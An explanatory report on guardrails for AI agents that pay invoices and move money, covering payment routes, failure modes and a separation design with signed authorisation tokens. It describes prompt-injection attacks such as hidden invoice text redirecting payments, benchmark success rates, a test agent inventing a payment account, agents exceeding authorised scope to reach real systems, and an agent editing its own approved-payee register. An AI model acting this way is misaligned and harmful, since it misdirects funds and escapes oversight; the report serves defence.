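# Guardrails for AI agents that execute financial transactions

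## How an AI agent's decision becomes a payment

An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, chooses steps and calls other programs to reach a goal. Banks, card networks and software companies have begun to connect agents to tools that move money, so that agents can start payments, transfers and trades as well as advise on them. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) points out that a mistaken trading signal moves no assets by itself, whereas a payment instruction changes who owns what. Guardrails are the limits and checks applied between the agent's decision and the movement of money, and where they can be placed depends on the route a payment takes.

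In an invented example, a software platform pays supplier invoices for many firms. One of them, a French company, has given the platform's agent a mandate, meaning a recorded permission with conditions and an end date. The agent may pay approved suppliers up to €10,000 a payment and €50,000 a day. An invoice for €9,200 arrives by email as a PDF.

### How a model reads an invoice

A language model takes in text and calculates a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Software picks one, normally with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building up whole sentences. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the American non-profit FinRegLab, contrasts this with the older models that banks use to screen for fraud, which always give the same output for the same input. A developer can reduce the randomness,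 but a small difference in layout or wording may still change the result. The French invoice shows its total as "9 200,00 €", with a space for the thousands and a comma for the cents. A good model will read that correctly nearly every time, but a rare misreading can lead to a wrong payment.

The model itself only produces text. The platform's developers turn it into an agent by giving it descriptions of tools, which are functions that look up a supplier, open a purchase order or pay a bill. A tool call is structured text that names one of these functions and fills in its inputs, such as `pay_supplier(supplier="S-114", amount=9200.00, currency="EUR")`. The surrounding software detects the call, runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step. For this invoice, the agent might look up the supplier, compare the bill with the purchase order and only then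 call the payment tool. It might also skip the comparison, because the model chooses the steps on each run unless their order is fixed in code.

The industry uses the word "agent" loosely. Quick and colleagues note that some firms apply it to chatbots that give advice but cannot act. Gong reserves it for systems that can start or materially shape a transaction under delegated authority. That definition excludes a customer-service bot, however fluent, but may include a simple script that controls a wallet. The invoice software has both a language model and the power to pay, and this combination creates the difficulty.

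The model receives the platform's instructions and the contents of the invoice as one run of text. Developers label the parts and train the model to respect the labels, but nothing inside the model enforces the separation. This allows prompt injection, in which the model wrongly treats text in an invoice, web page or other material it reads as an instruction. Suppose the PDF of the €9,200 invoice has an extra line, in white type on a white page, saying that head office has approved a new bank account for this supplier and that all payments must go there today. A clerk would not see the line, but software that extracts the PDF's text would include it, and the model may then write a tool call with an attacker's account in it.

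### From the tool call to the supplier's account

No money has moved yet. The payment function turns the tool call into a payment instruction, a message in the bank's required format that contains the payer's account, the supplier's account number, the amount, the currency, the date and a reference. The platform sends it to the French firm's bank using credentials that the bank recognises. The bank receives a correctly formatted order from a known customer's system. The order may contain no sign that a language model picked the payee, and the bank cannot tell from it whether the model read the invoice properly.

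To decide whether to accept the payment, the bank checks the credentials and the balance and screens for fraud and sanctions. If it accepts, it debits €9,200. The banks then clear the payment by exchanging payment messages and working out what each owes the others. They settle by paying those amounts, usually through their accounts at a central bank. The supplier's bank credits the supplier.

Accounting software then subtracts €9,200 from both the amount the firm owes the supplier and the firm's recorded bank balance. This entry can be wrong. If the platform books the payment when it sends the instruction and the bank refuses it an hour later, the ledger shows a payment that the supplier has not received.

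### When the money cannot be called back

The French firm's right to cancel a transfer ends before the transfer settles. Under the European Union's second Payment Services Directive, a payer may not revoke an order once the payer's bank has received it, though an order dated for a later day can be revoked until the end of the business day before. (A business customer can agree different terms with its bank.) If an agent pays as soon as an invoice arrives, the firm can therefore lose this right before any person has looked at the bill. The firm can still ask for a recall, in which its bank requests the money back from the supplier's bank, but the recall usually succeeds only if the holder of the receiving account consents, and a fraudster will not.

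Other ways of paying put the line elsewhere, and they differ even more in what the payer can do afterwards.

| Way of paying | When the payee has the money | When the payer loses the power to cancel alone | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | Approval takes seconds; the money usually follows within days | At approval | A refund from the merchant, or a chargeback, which is a dispute through the card issuer, often possible for about 120 days |
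| Ordinary euro bank transfer | By the end of the next business day | When the payer's bank receives the order | A recall request |
| Instant euro transfer | Within ten seconds, at any hour | In practice, on sending | A recall request, by which time the recipient may have moved the money on |
| Stablecoin transfer (a digital token pegged to a currency) | Seconds to minutes, depending on the blockchain | In practice, once the sender has signed and broadcast it | Voluntary return by the recipient; some issuers can freeze tokens |

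Cards differ from the other payment methods because the card networks' own rules give the buyer a way to seek a reversal. That suits small purchases from strangers, but suppliers who send €9,200 invoices mostly want a bank transfer. Stablecoins are at the other extreme on reversibility, and their transfers don't take long enough to provide a cooling-off period. Business Standard's *JPMorgan, Hyundai Card test AI agents that can execute forex deals* reports that in a July 2026 test, a $20,000 stablecoin transfer between Hyundai Motor subsidiaries in the United States and Mexico took seven minutes on average, including verification.

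So for everything in the table except cards, detecting an error later will often be too late. Useful checks have to happen before the bank receives the instruction or the wallet signs the transaction.

### Whose agent, and whose money

Shopping agents already buy goods for individual consumers, usually by card. Quick and colleagues describe how, in 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent needed the user's approval for a purchase and had been trained by OpenAI to refuse bank transfers. *Roboții AI încep să facă plăți cu cardul* (Arvinte, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that by November 2026 Meta's assistants, including Muse, could buy with a cardholder's consent. The payment company Stripe supports such purchases with Visa and Mastercard tokens, which hide the real card number and can have a spending limit. Where tokens do not work, Stripe issues a single-use virtual card for the exact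 price.

Some companies restrict agents' purchases, though. Amazon blocked Muse's purchases in September, while Walmart lets customers authorise agents. JPMorgan Chase blocks agents whose users have simply given them a card number, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).

Shopping agents that pay from a bank account are further behind. The Paypers' *Papa John's, TrueLayer test AI-led Pay by Bank* (2026) describes a British pilot in which an agent orders a pizza and pays from the customer's linked account. The customer sets spending limits with the bank, Lloyds, which checks every payment against them and declines any that goes over. The agent never receives a password. The partners ran the pilot in a testing programme of the Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator, and showed the results on 26 November. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Gives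 Bank Accounts a Bigger Role in AI Shopping* (2026) reports that Mastercard and Krungthai Bank were still exploring the idea in Thailand on 1 December.

A bank's own agent works inside the bank's systems. Most examples so far handle information about payments. BNY and DBS use agents for back-office work. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) describes a fund manager in Hong Kong who emails BNY about a transfer that has not settled, when it is the middle of the night in New York. An agent can read the message and pull the records.

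SUERF's *From prompts to payments* summarises experiments by Aldasoro and Desai (2025), who had an AI agent act as a bank's cash manager. They told the agent what funds the bank had available, which payments were pending and how likely an urgent one was to arrive. The scenarios were stylised and did not use a live payment system.

A company's treasury or invoice agent, as in the €9,200 example, moves larger sums, often to the same payees every month. iProUP's *JPMorgan prueba agentes de IA que hacen pagos y cambian divisas* (2026) describes the most detailed recent trial, in which JPMorgan and the South Korean card company Hyundai Card simulated the treasury of a group with European subsidiaries. Whenever the Frankfurt subsidiary's account fell below €4.5 million, Hyundai Card's agent had to top it up with pounds from London. It collected three quotes, two of them from simulated banks, and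 took the best one to buy up to €800,000. An agent on Kinexys, JPMorgan's private blockchain, checked the Hyundai Card agent's identity and authority before executing the trade. The system refused requests beyond the limits or sent them to a human, and it blocked one deal that would have pushed the sterling balance below its minimum.

No real funds moved, and JPMorgan has given no date for a commercial launch. Kinexys built both agents, and Hyundai Card wrote the scenarios and the permissions. The blocked deal shows that the rule worked once, but it gives little evidence of how the rule would perform against someone trying to get around it.

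An agent with a crypto wallet can make payments without a bank. Whoever holds the wallet's private key can sign a transfer, and software can hold a key. For this reason Gong expects decentralised finance, financial services that run as programs on public blockchains, to be the first testing ground for agents that deal with one another. A blockchain address doesn't require the identity check or account opening that a conventional bank does. Coinbase's x402 scheme lets an agent pay in stablecoins over ordinary web connections for data or access to another program. Trading algorithms have moved money without human input on each trade for years, but Gong notes that they usually operate within one institution and one strategy, under that institution's controls. An agent with a wallet might buy data from one service, analysis from another and trade execution from a third, with no single firm overseeing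 the whole process.

### How far this had gone by late 2026

*Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, called agentic commerce "very small in the big scheme" of Visa's size. Visa had nearly 50 live AI partners in October 2026 and expected to double that number within months. It processed 281 billion transactions in the year but did not disclose how many came from agents. It named automatic invoice payments among the first uses likely to gain commercial traction.

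Mastercard's management also spoke of "early days", with volumes not yet significant but rising every week, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* (2026). One of Mastercard's first large deployments is Shop Pay, Shopify's checkout service. Both networks sell products for this market and would gain from making it look big, so their modest claims are fairly believable.

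Hobart-Williams relays an estimate, which Mastercard cited in July, that agents mediated 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value. This is the closest thing to a market-wide figure. If it is right, the average agent-mediated order is worth about half the average online order. "Mediated" is vague and may include sales where the agent found the product and a person paid. The estimate does not cover invoices or treasury transfers.

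Surveys of financial firms give much higher numbers, but they measure adoption of agentic AI in general, not how many firms let agents make payments. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, published in April 2026, 52% of industry respondents were adopting agentic AI, with 29% at the pilot stage and 23% beyond it. The most common uses of AI in the survey were internal, such as process automation and software engineering. Consumers are also wary of letting agents make payments. In survey data that PYMNTS published in December, more than half of shoppers would let an agent search and compare products, but only 6% would let it buy on its own.

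Chia Der Jiun, managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, said in a speech on 19 November that "we are at an early stage of agentic use", according to The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*. He said many financial institutions had yet to set terms or open channels for customers' agents, and that the authority planned a test environment for corporate treasury and payments. Some customers were already giving agents the logins to their financial accounts, which Chia advised against because there was "insufficient assurance of safety".

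## How agents go wrong when they handle money

An agent can make a bad payment in five main ways. It may misread the data, draw a wrong conclusion from data it read correctly, follow text that an attacker planted, do something nobody asked it to do, or take a series of reasonable steps that add up to a bad result. One payment can involve several of these, but they are worth separating because a defence against one often doesn't prevent another. Researchers have concentrated on attackers, so there is much better data on manipulation than on ordinary mistakes.

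### Misread data

Suppose the €9,200 invoice also shows, near the bottom, that the French firm has already paid a €4,000 deposit and owes only €5,200. An agent that pays the larger figure overpays by €4,000. The supplier is on the approved list and the amount is under €10,000, so nothing about the payment looks odd.

Tests of whether agents finish their tasks give a rough idea of how common mistakes are. In *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the leading models of the day completed fewer than 66% of 97 office, travel and banking tasks, with no attacker present. Models have improved a great deal since then. But in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish capability from reliability, which means succeeding consistently at the same task. If a model misreads one invoice in a thousand,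 a platform that handles 20,000 invoices a month could make 20 wrong payments. Reid and colleagues also point out that agents do best in programming, where errors surface quickly. An overpayment may go unnoticed until someone checks the accounts.

### Wrong conclusions from correct data

A supplier sends a bill for €9,200 and, a week later, a reminder for the same amount with a new reference number. The agent reads both documents correctly but mistakes them for separate bills and pays twice.

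*Context Is Not Authority* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists several errors of this type. An agent may use an outdated fee quote or account balance, or turn a weak market signal into a firm instruction to buy. It may also treat a record of a reserved budget as permission to spend it. In the invoice example, the accounting system might set aside €9,200 when the bill arrives, and the agent might take that entry as proof that a manager had approved the payment. The paper draws partly on three failures at a digital-asset platform. It describes only one in detail, a mild case in which a customer-service agent repeated a correct answer after the conversation had moved on. Tang and colleagues don't estimate how often these errors occur.

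Microsoft's simulated market provides better numbers. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes up to 100 customers' agents and 300 businesses' agents that search, negotiate and pay. Each customer wants certain dishes or building services, along with extras such as outdoor seating, at the lowest price. The customer's gain from a purchase is

U = V × F − P

where V is what the purchase is worth to the customer, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. A cheap dinner at a restaurant without the outdoor seating therefore counts as a pure loss.

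When the researchers gave the agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. In a separate test with ordinary search, increasing the number of results from three to 100 cut the customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few of the businesses on the list. Every model also strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time, and in some settings GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took a later one. The agents did this without being deceived, and a treasury agent with the same habit would collect three currency quotes and take the first, even if a later one was better.

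Anthropic reported losing money to errors like these. In Project Vend, in 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, buying stock and setting prices. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, gave discounts to staff who talked it into them, and for a time told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up. The sums were small, but an invented account number in a €9,200 transfer would be a serious error.

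### Manipulation through what the agent reads

Debenedetti and colleagues built one of the first banking tests of prompt injection, the attack used in the hidden line in the supplier's PDF. Their simulated bank gives an agent 11 tools and 16 user tasks, such as paying the bill in a named file. The attacker has nine goals, one of which is to get the agent to send them as much money as possible. The researchers paired every task with every goal, for a total of 144 tests, and planted the attacker's text in material the agent would read. A program then checked the bank's records to see whether the attacker had succeeded.

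Across all the test environments, including three outside banking, an attack that addressed GPT-4o and its user by name achieved the attacker's goal in 47.7% of cases. More capable models were easier to attack at the time, partly because weaker models that were deceived then failed to carry out the attacker's instructions. A simple defence, having the model choose its tools before it read anything untrusted, reduced the success rate to 7.5%. This defence doesn't work when the tools needed for the task are also enough for the attack, as they were in 17% of the tests. An invoice agent always has this weakness because it needs the payment tool to do its job.

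An invoice agent also cannot ignore what outsiders write, because someone who tells it to "pay this bill" expects it to take the payee and the amount from the bill. *AutoDojo* (2026) reuses the 16 banking tasks and classes 11 of them as leaving some parameters unspecified.

Later tests used stronger attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its answer to the user showed no sign of it. After such an attack, the French firm would read "invoice paid" and have no reason to look further. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

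Unlike most criminals, contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. But a criminal can keep trying. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded only 0.5% of the time on average, yet at least one worked in 13 of 37 scenarios. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's own figures for the same model on programming tasks, where an automated attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, an attacker with a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time, so some of the tasks were clearly much harder to attack than others. A 63% success rate would still be too high for an agent with access to a bank account.

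Two benchmarks test financial work more directly. *FinVault* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) contains 31 scenarios based on real regulatory cases and gives agents databases they can change, so a successful attack leaves an altered record. It tested ten models with 856 attacks each. In the payment scenarios, the attack success rate ranged from 6.2% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 41.1% against two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Only 112 of the 856 attacks were in these scenarios, so small differences between models mean little.

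In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents in working copies of services such as PayPal and Gmail. In the financial services, agents often ignored even obvious injections, and attacks succeeded less often than in email and calendars. This is only partly reassuring about the invoice platform, because its agent reads email before it pays anyone.

False information can be enough to manipulate an agent, even without a planted instruction. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) describes trading agents that received false reports, such as one that a company's chief executive had been arrested. Five of the strongest attacks, each tried on five shares, succeeded 65.3% of the time against GPT-4o mini, 44.0% against GPT-4o and 45.0% against GPT-5. Ordinary misinformation would probably succeed less often, since these attacks had already worked well. But training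 a model to ignore planted commands won't protect it here, because a trading agent is supposed to react to news. The French firm faces a similar risk from a convincing invoice for work that nobody did.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception. Researchers at OpenAI trained a model to find prompt injections and, in an authorised test, used it to attack an agent running a real vending machine in the company's office. The agent, by Andon Labs, set the machine's prices and ordered its stock. After practising on a simulation, the attacking model got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. The agent accepted a false claim that the message came from an administrator.

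### Going beyond the task

Suppose an invoice is genuine but the supplier has changed banks, so the account number on it doesn't match the firm's supplier register. The agent happens to have permission to edit the register, so it updates the entry and pays. Because the money reaches the right company, the firm may never notice that the agent is now deciding which payees are approved. The next new account number may come from a fraudster, and the agent could pay it in the same way.

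Instructions to the model are weak protection against this, and so is a model's apparent disapproval of an action. Chen and colleagues found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's toolkits frequently carried out a harmful action and only then refused to do it. A refusal at that point cannot stop an instant transfer. They think this happens because the software can run several tool calls as a batch, without the model considering each one. *Magentic Marketplace* reports similar behaviour in a small open model, Qwen3-14b, which criticised its own wrong actions while taking them and also made purchases without any criteria for choosing.

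In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their frontier agents had acted outside their authorised scope during security tests and had got into real organisations' systems. The developers had meant the agents to stay inside a test environment, but in Anthropic's case the tests were misconfigured. These agents were not paying bills, so the disclosures give no estimate of how often an invoice agent would overstep. They do show that an agent can leave the environment its developers intended, so a payment platform that relies on its agent staying within a boundary needs to know that the boundary works.

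### Reasonable steps, bad total

The order is for €9,200 in total, but the supplier asks for €9,200 as a deposit, €9,200 for materials and €9,200 on delivery. Staged payments are common, the supplier is on the list and each request is within the limit. The agent pays all three, so the firm overpays by €18,400. Checking each payment separately would not catch this. If the requests kept coming on the same day, the €50,000 daily limit would stop the sixth payment, after the firm had paid €46,000.

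This can happen by accident. Reid and colleagues note that in long tasks with no easy way to check the plan, early errors compound over every later step. If the agent started by mistakenly recording the order as worth €27,600, all three payments would be reasonable given that figure.

An attacker can also cause a harmful payment by planting several instructions that each look like something a real user might want. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a planted email added a task to update the user's emergency contact, and a message elsewhere added a task to send a deposit to the emergency contact. When the agent followed an instruction in a calendar note to work through its to-do list, it sent money to the attacker.

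### Will better models make outside limits unnecessary?

Some of these failures should become rarer as models improve, and there is a serious argument that outside limits will be needed only temporarily. The best evidence for it comes from Wallace and colleagues, who trained an attacking model and several defending models against one another. They rewarded the attacker for successful injections and the defenders for resisting them and still finishing the task. They then used the attacks to train GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in mid-2026. When they reran successful attacks from the public contest on GPT-5.6, none worked. In a new exercise modelled on the contest, the attacking model wrote new attacks, and fewer than 4% succeeded.

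Fixed limits also have weaknesses. They can't distinguish a fake €9,200 invoice from a real one when the supplier it names usually bills that amount, whereas a good enough model might detect that nobody ordered the work. Limits also delay legitimate payments. And people often fall for invoice fraud, yet firms still let them pay bills, so it seems odd to demand perfection from software.

But progress on money tasks has been uneven. Each row of this table compares two models from the same developer on the same test.

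| Test | Older model: attacks that succeeded | Newer model: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of winning contest attacks (Dziemian and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 45% | Gemini 3 Pro: 16% |
| Payment scenarios (Yang and colleagues) | GPT-4o: 34.8% | GPT-5 Mini: 21.4% |
| False information for trading agents (*Fake News, Real Crashes*) | GPT-4o: 44.0% | GPT-5: 45.0% |

More capable models aren't reliably better at resisting attacks. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's score on hard science questions and its resistance to prompt injection, and with only 13 models, that link could easily be chance. The developer's training seemed to matter more. A model that resists attackers can still make poor decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest model to manipulate in Microsoft's market, but it was also one of the two that always took the first offer in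 some settings.

Low attack success rates may also last only until someone trains an attacker against the new model. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), an attacking model with ten attempts at first succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra in 6.1% of cases, then in 45.0% after further training against Terra. The same attacker reached only 7.3% against GPT-5.6 Sol, a more robust and more expensive version, but the researchers couldn't afford to train it on Sol. On everyday tasks it succeeded against Sol 2.5% of the time with ten attempts, which is encouraging, but it is unknown whether the rate would stay that low against a well-funded criminal. Wallace and colleagues themselves call robustness "far from solved", and GPT-5.6 resisted some of their harder held-out attacks only a little over half the time.

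Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026) argue in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* that an inference, however accurate, should not by itself give software the right to move money. In their scripted comparison, checks outside the model did better than rules in its prompt. The way firms treat clerks supports their argument. Firms trust their clerks but still cap what one person can pay without a second signature, partly so they know in advance how much one bad day can cost.

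If the share of attacks that succeed against the French firm's agent falls from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand, losses become rarer, but a successful attack can still take whatever the agent has the power to send. A working daily limit of €50,000 caps the firm's losses through the agent at that amount per day, whichever model the platform uses. Better models are therefore a good reason to raise limits or send fewer payments to a human for review, but not yet a good reason to let the model enforce its own limits.

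## Separating the proposal of a payment from the authority to execute it

A model's output is uncertain because it can vary from run to run and a stranger's text can influence it. A payment either goes through or doesn't, so an agent with 97% confidence in an account number still sends the full €9,200. Something has to turn the uncertain output into a yes or no, and Gong and colleagues argue that the model can't do this itself because a component cannot reliably police authority it can also bypass.

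If the platform writes the €10,000 limit and the list of approved suppliers into the agent's instructions, an injection that changes which account the model writes can also change how the model applies the rule about accounts. Authority to pay therefore has to come from something the model can't alter. Gong and colleagues call their design Authority–Inference Separation, where "inference" means the model's process of producing an answer.

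The argument supports separation, but it doesn't show that the separate component must be ordinary code. A second language model, running where the first can't reach it, would also be separate, and Gong and colleagues don't claim that code is always safer than AI. Code does have the advantage of giving the same answer to the same inputs, so an auditor can rerun a decision. Hidden text in a PDF also has no effect on code that compares two account numbers, but it might mislead a second model that reads the same PDF.

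*Computation Is Not Authority* (2026) makes a parallel argument that an agent can now go from an instruction to a payment system without passing a decision point that a person controls. When software only made recommendations, its text had to pass through logins, operating-system permissions and human review before it had any real consequence. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and is not a standard.

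### The reference monitor

Computer scientists faced a version of this problem when many users began to share one machine. Their solution was the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a protected file or device. James Anderson described it in a 1972 report for the US Air Force. Programs must be unable to bypass or tamper with the monitor, and it must be small enough for people to examine thoroughly, which they can't do with a language model but can do with the line of code that compares €9,200 with €10,000.

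Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder later used the term "complete mediation" for the requirement that a system check every access to every object. On the invoice platform, this covers every route to the bank, including the month-end batch job and a developer's test script. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principles to agents and connects prompt injection to another old problem, the confused deputy. In the original example, a compiler had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the bills. Similarly, the supplier has no authority over the French firm's money, but the supplier's PDF names the account, and the invoice agent has the authority to pay it.

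The traditional solution is a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies one thing and lets its holder act on it. An agent then has no general power to pay that an outsider could redirect to a new account. The holder can pass on a weaker capability but never a stronger one. Suppose the platform's main agent may pay any approved supplier up to €10,000, and it delegates electricity bills to a second agent with a €2,000 limit. An injection that reaches the second agent can make it pay at most €2,000, and only to an approved electricity supplier. Tallam defines an agent's effective authority as what every link in such a chain allows.

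Ordinary access control is too coarse for this. It can establish that the agent may use the payment function, but not whether it may send this amount to this account. Tallam adds that many existing systems judge each request without considering earlier ones, so they would approve all three of the staged requests for €9,200. In his prototype, the core of the decision took less than ten microseconds. Looking up balances and supplier records would take longer, but the full check is unlikely to be too slow, even for an instant transfer. Tallam has not yet tested the full system with a live agent.

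### The €9,200 invoice, step by step

In the separated design, the agent outputs a proposal, which is a structured request for one exact transaction. Gong and colleagues call it a "financial action intent". It contains the payer, payee, amount, currency, payment system and purpose, along with the mandate it relies on and the sources the agent used. The agent can attach an explanation, such as a claim that the supplier confirmed a new account by telephone, but the explanation has no effect on the decision to execute the payment.

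The proposal goes to an authorisation service, which is ordinary code outside the model. Gong and colleagues write its decision as

C(I, G, A, P, Q, S, H) ∈ {(τ, r), (⊥, r)}

The service takes seven inputs and returns either a token τ or a refusal ⊥, in both cases with a reason code r.

| Input | Meaning | For this invoice |
|---|---|---|
| I | The proposal | €9,200 to the supplier's account, by ordinary euro transfer |
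| G | The registered agent, the person who answers for it, and the approvals behind its mandate | The invoice agent; the French firm's finance director |
| A | The active mandate | Approved suppliers, €10,000 a payment, €50,000 a day |
| P | The current version of the rules | Version 14 |
| Q | A record of the quality of the information used | A PDF from outside the firm, marked untrusted |
| S | The financial and operational state at that moment | €18,000 already paid today; enough money in the account |
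| H | Any human approval the rules require | None at this amount |

The payment would bring the day's total to €27,200, the supplier is on the list and the mandate hasn't expired, so the service grants a token. If the account number had been unknown, the service would have refused and returned a code such as `PAYEE_NOT_APPROVED`, which records the rule that decided the outcome. A model's explanation of its own reasons is only more generated text. It may help an engineer find a fault, but it doesn't prove why the payment went through.

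The token works only for this payment. Software writes the proposal's fields in a fixed order and format and runs them through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint, h(I). Changing one digit of the account number changes the fingerprint, and if the hash function is sound, nobody has a practical way to construct another proposal with the same fingerprint. The service puts the fingerprint, an expiry time and a nonce (a number it uses only once) in the token, then signs the token with a key the agent does not have.

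A separate component, the executor, holds the credentials for the bank. It pays under this rule:

Execute(I, t) = 1 ⇔ Verify(τ) = 1 ∧ Bind(τ, h(I)) = 1 ∧ t < t_exp ∧ Unused(n) = 1

In words, the executor pays at time t only if the signature is genuine, the token's fingerprint matches the proposal, the token hasn't expired, and nobody has used its nonce n before. Suppose the service issues a token at 10:00:00, valid for one minute, and the executor receives it with the proposal at 10:00:04. All four conditions hold, so the executor sends the order and marks the nonce as used in the same indivisible operation. This prevents two copies of the token that arrive together from both triggering a payment.

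Suppose malicious code changes the payee's account number at 10:00:02, after the approval. The signature is still genuine, the token is fresh and unused, and €9,200 is still within the limit. But the executor calculates the fingerprint of the altered proposal, finds that it doesn't match, and refuses the payment. The attacker would need a new token for the new account, and the service won't issue one for a payee that isn't on the list.

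The fingerprint covers only what the proposal contains, so the proposal should include the supplier's bank account number. If the payee field holds only the supplier's number, S-114, somebody could change the account listed for S-114 in the supplier register between approval and payment. The fingerprint would still match, and the money would go to the wrong account.

Other facts can also change in those few seconds. The firm might withdraw the mandate at 10:00:03, and the payment rule as written includes no second check of the mandate or the balance. The executor in Gong and colleagues' prototype did, however, confirm that the policy was current. A short expiry limits the damage. Single use doesn't help if the connection to the bank fails after the executor sends the order, because the platform then has an unknown outcome, a payment it submitted without learning the result.

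### What the 36 attacks tested

Gong and colleagues compared three designs in a scripted test. In the first, the agent had direct access to the payment function. In the second, which they call a prompt policy, the agent's surrounding software ran common checks before payment but had no tokens. The third was the separated design. They wrote nine attacks and two valid cases for each of four areas (treasury, trade finance, lending and investment operations), or 36 attacks and eight valid cases in total. Four further cases covered services that were paid for but never delivered.

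Direct access accepted all 36 attacks, the prompt policy accepted 20, and the separated design accepted none. Each design accepted all eight valid cases.

| Attack | Prompt policy | Where the separated design stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount over the limit | Blocked | Authorisation service |
| Asset outside the mandate | Blocked | Authorisation service |
| Expired mandate | Blocked | Authorisation service |
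| Missing approval | Blocked | Authorisation service |
| Outdated policy | Accepted | Authorisation service |
| Prompt injection | Accepted | Authorisation service |
| Payee changed after the check | Accepted | Executor, by the fingerprint |
| Payment system changed after the check | Accepted | Executor, by the fingerprint |
| Same payment submitted again | Accepted | Executor, by the nonce |

These numbers are much weaker evidence than they look. The researchers called no live language model, so no model read the injected text or had a chance to resist it. The prompt policy's 20 failures are the five attacks it had no defence against, repeated in four areas, so they don't measure how often real rules in a real prompt fail. The zero was also built into the test, because the researchers wrote both the attacks and the checks that stop them. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that they expected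 results of exactly zero or one wherever a mechanism was mandatory or absent.

The test does confirm that their code implements the design. A check that finishes before the payment call can't detect a change made between the two, however good the check is. The two substitution attacks illustrate this, though it holds without any experiment. The test didn't cover stolen keys, colluding staff, a compromised authorisation service or many simultaneous requests, and its eight valid cases are too few to show how often the design would refuse a genuine but unusual invoice. A persuasive trial would use live models, an outside team of attackers and a large set of ordinary bills.

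### Singapore's version

On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore published a white paper, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), written with banks, card networks and technology companies. SAFR proposes a checkpoint between every agent decision and its execution. Banks already review models before deploying them and audit records afterwards, but according to the paper, often nobody checks at the moment of action.

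Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components. An agent identity component first matches the agent to an entry in a register. A controls repository holds rules from the institution's policies, the law, product terms and the customer's mandate. A disposition engine applies those rules to the proposed action and chooses an outcome. An audit log records every decision in a form that reveals later tampering. The components share a "governance envelope", a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence.

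The engine has four possible outcomes. An institution might set it to auto-execute the €9,200 invoice, deny a bill for €12,000, and escalate a known supplier's new account number to a person. The fourth outcome, observe, lets an action proceed but flags it for monitoring, according to Fintech News Singapore. This may suit a draft letter to a client, but it is a poor choice for an instant transfer because the money will have gone before anyone looks at the flag.

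*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists reversibility, the sum involved, the harm to the customer, regulatory sensitivity and how unusual the action is as the factors that should guide the engine. Boksic writes for a company that sells software for monitoring calls between programs, so he has an interest in finding gaps that such software fills. But he quotes the white paper at length, and his account shows that SAFR differs from Gong and colleagues' approach by combining fixed rules, such as exposure limits, with controls that are often probabilistic, such as a judgement about the quality of the agent's evidence.

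A probabilistic control such as a fraud model can preserve the separation if it can only turn an approval into a refusal or an escalation. Its errors may then delay payments, but they can't authorize them. If a favourable score can replace a missing approval, the platform is again letting an uncertain output authorize payments, and an attacker has a second model to deceive.

An institution can install SAFR in two ways. With native integration, the agent produces the governance record before each action. With a gateway, separate software intercepts the agent's outgoing calls. The gateway is closer to a reference monitor, provided no call can bypass it. Native integration is safe only if the executor refuses everything that lacks an approval, because otherwise an agent could skip the record and still pay. The record may also be false. Boksic reports the white paper's own warning that a sophisticated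 injection could fabricate an internally consistent account of the agent's steps. For the invoice, the service should therefore fetch the purchase order itself rather than rely on the agent's statement that it compared the two.

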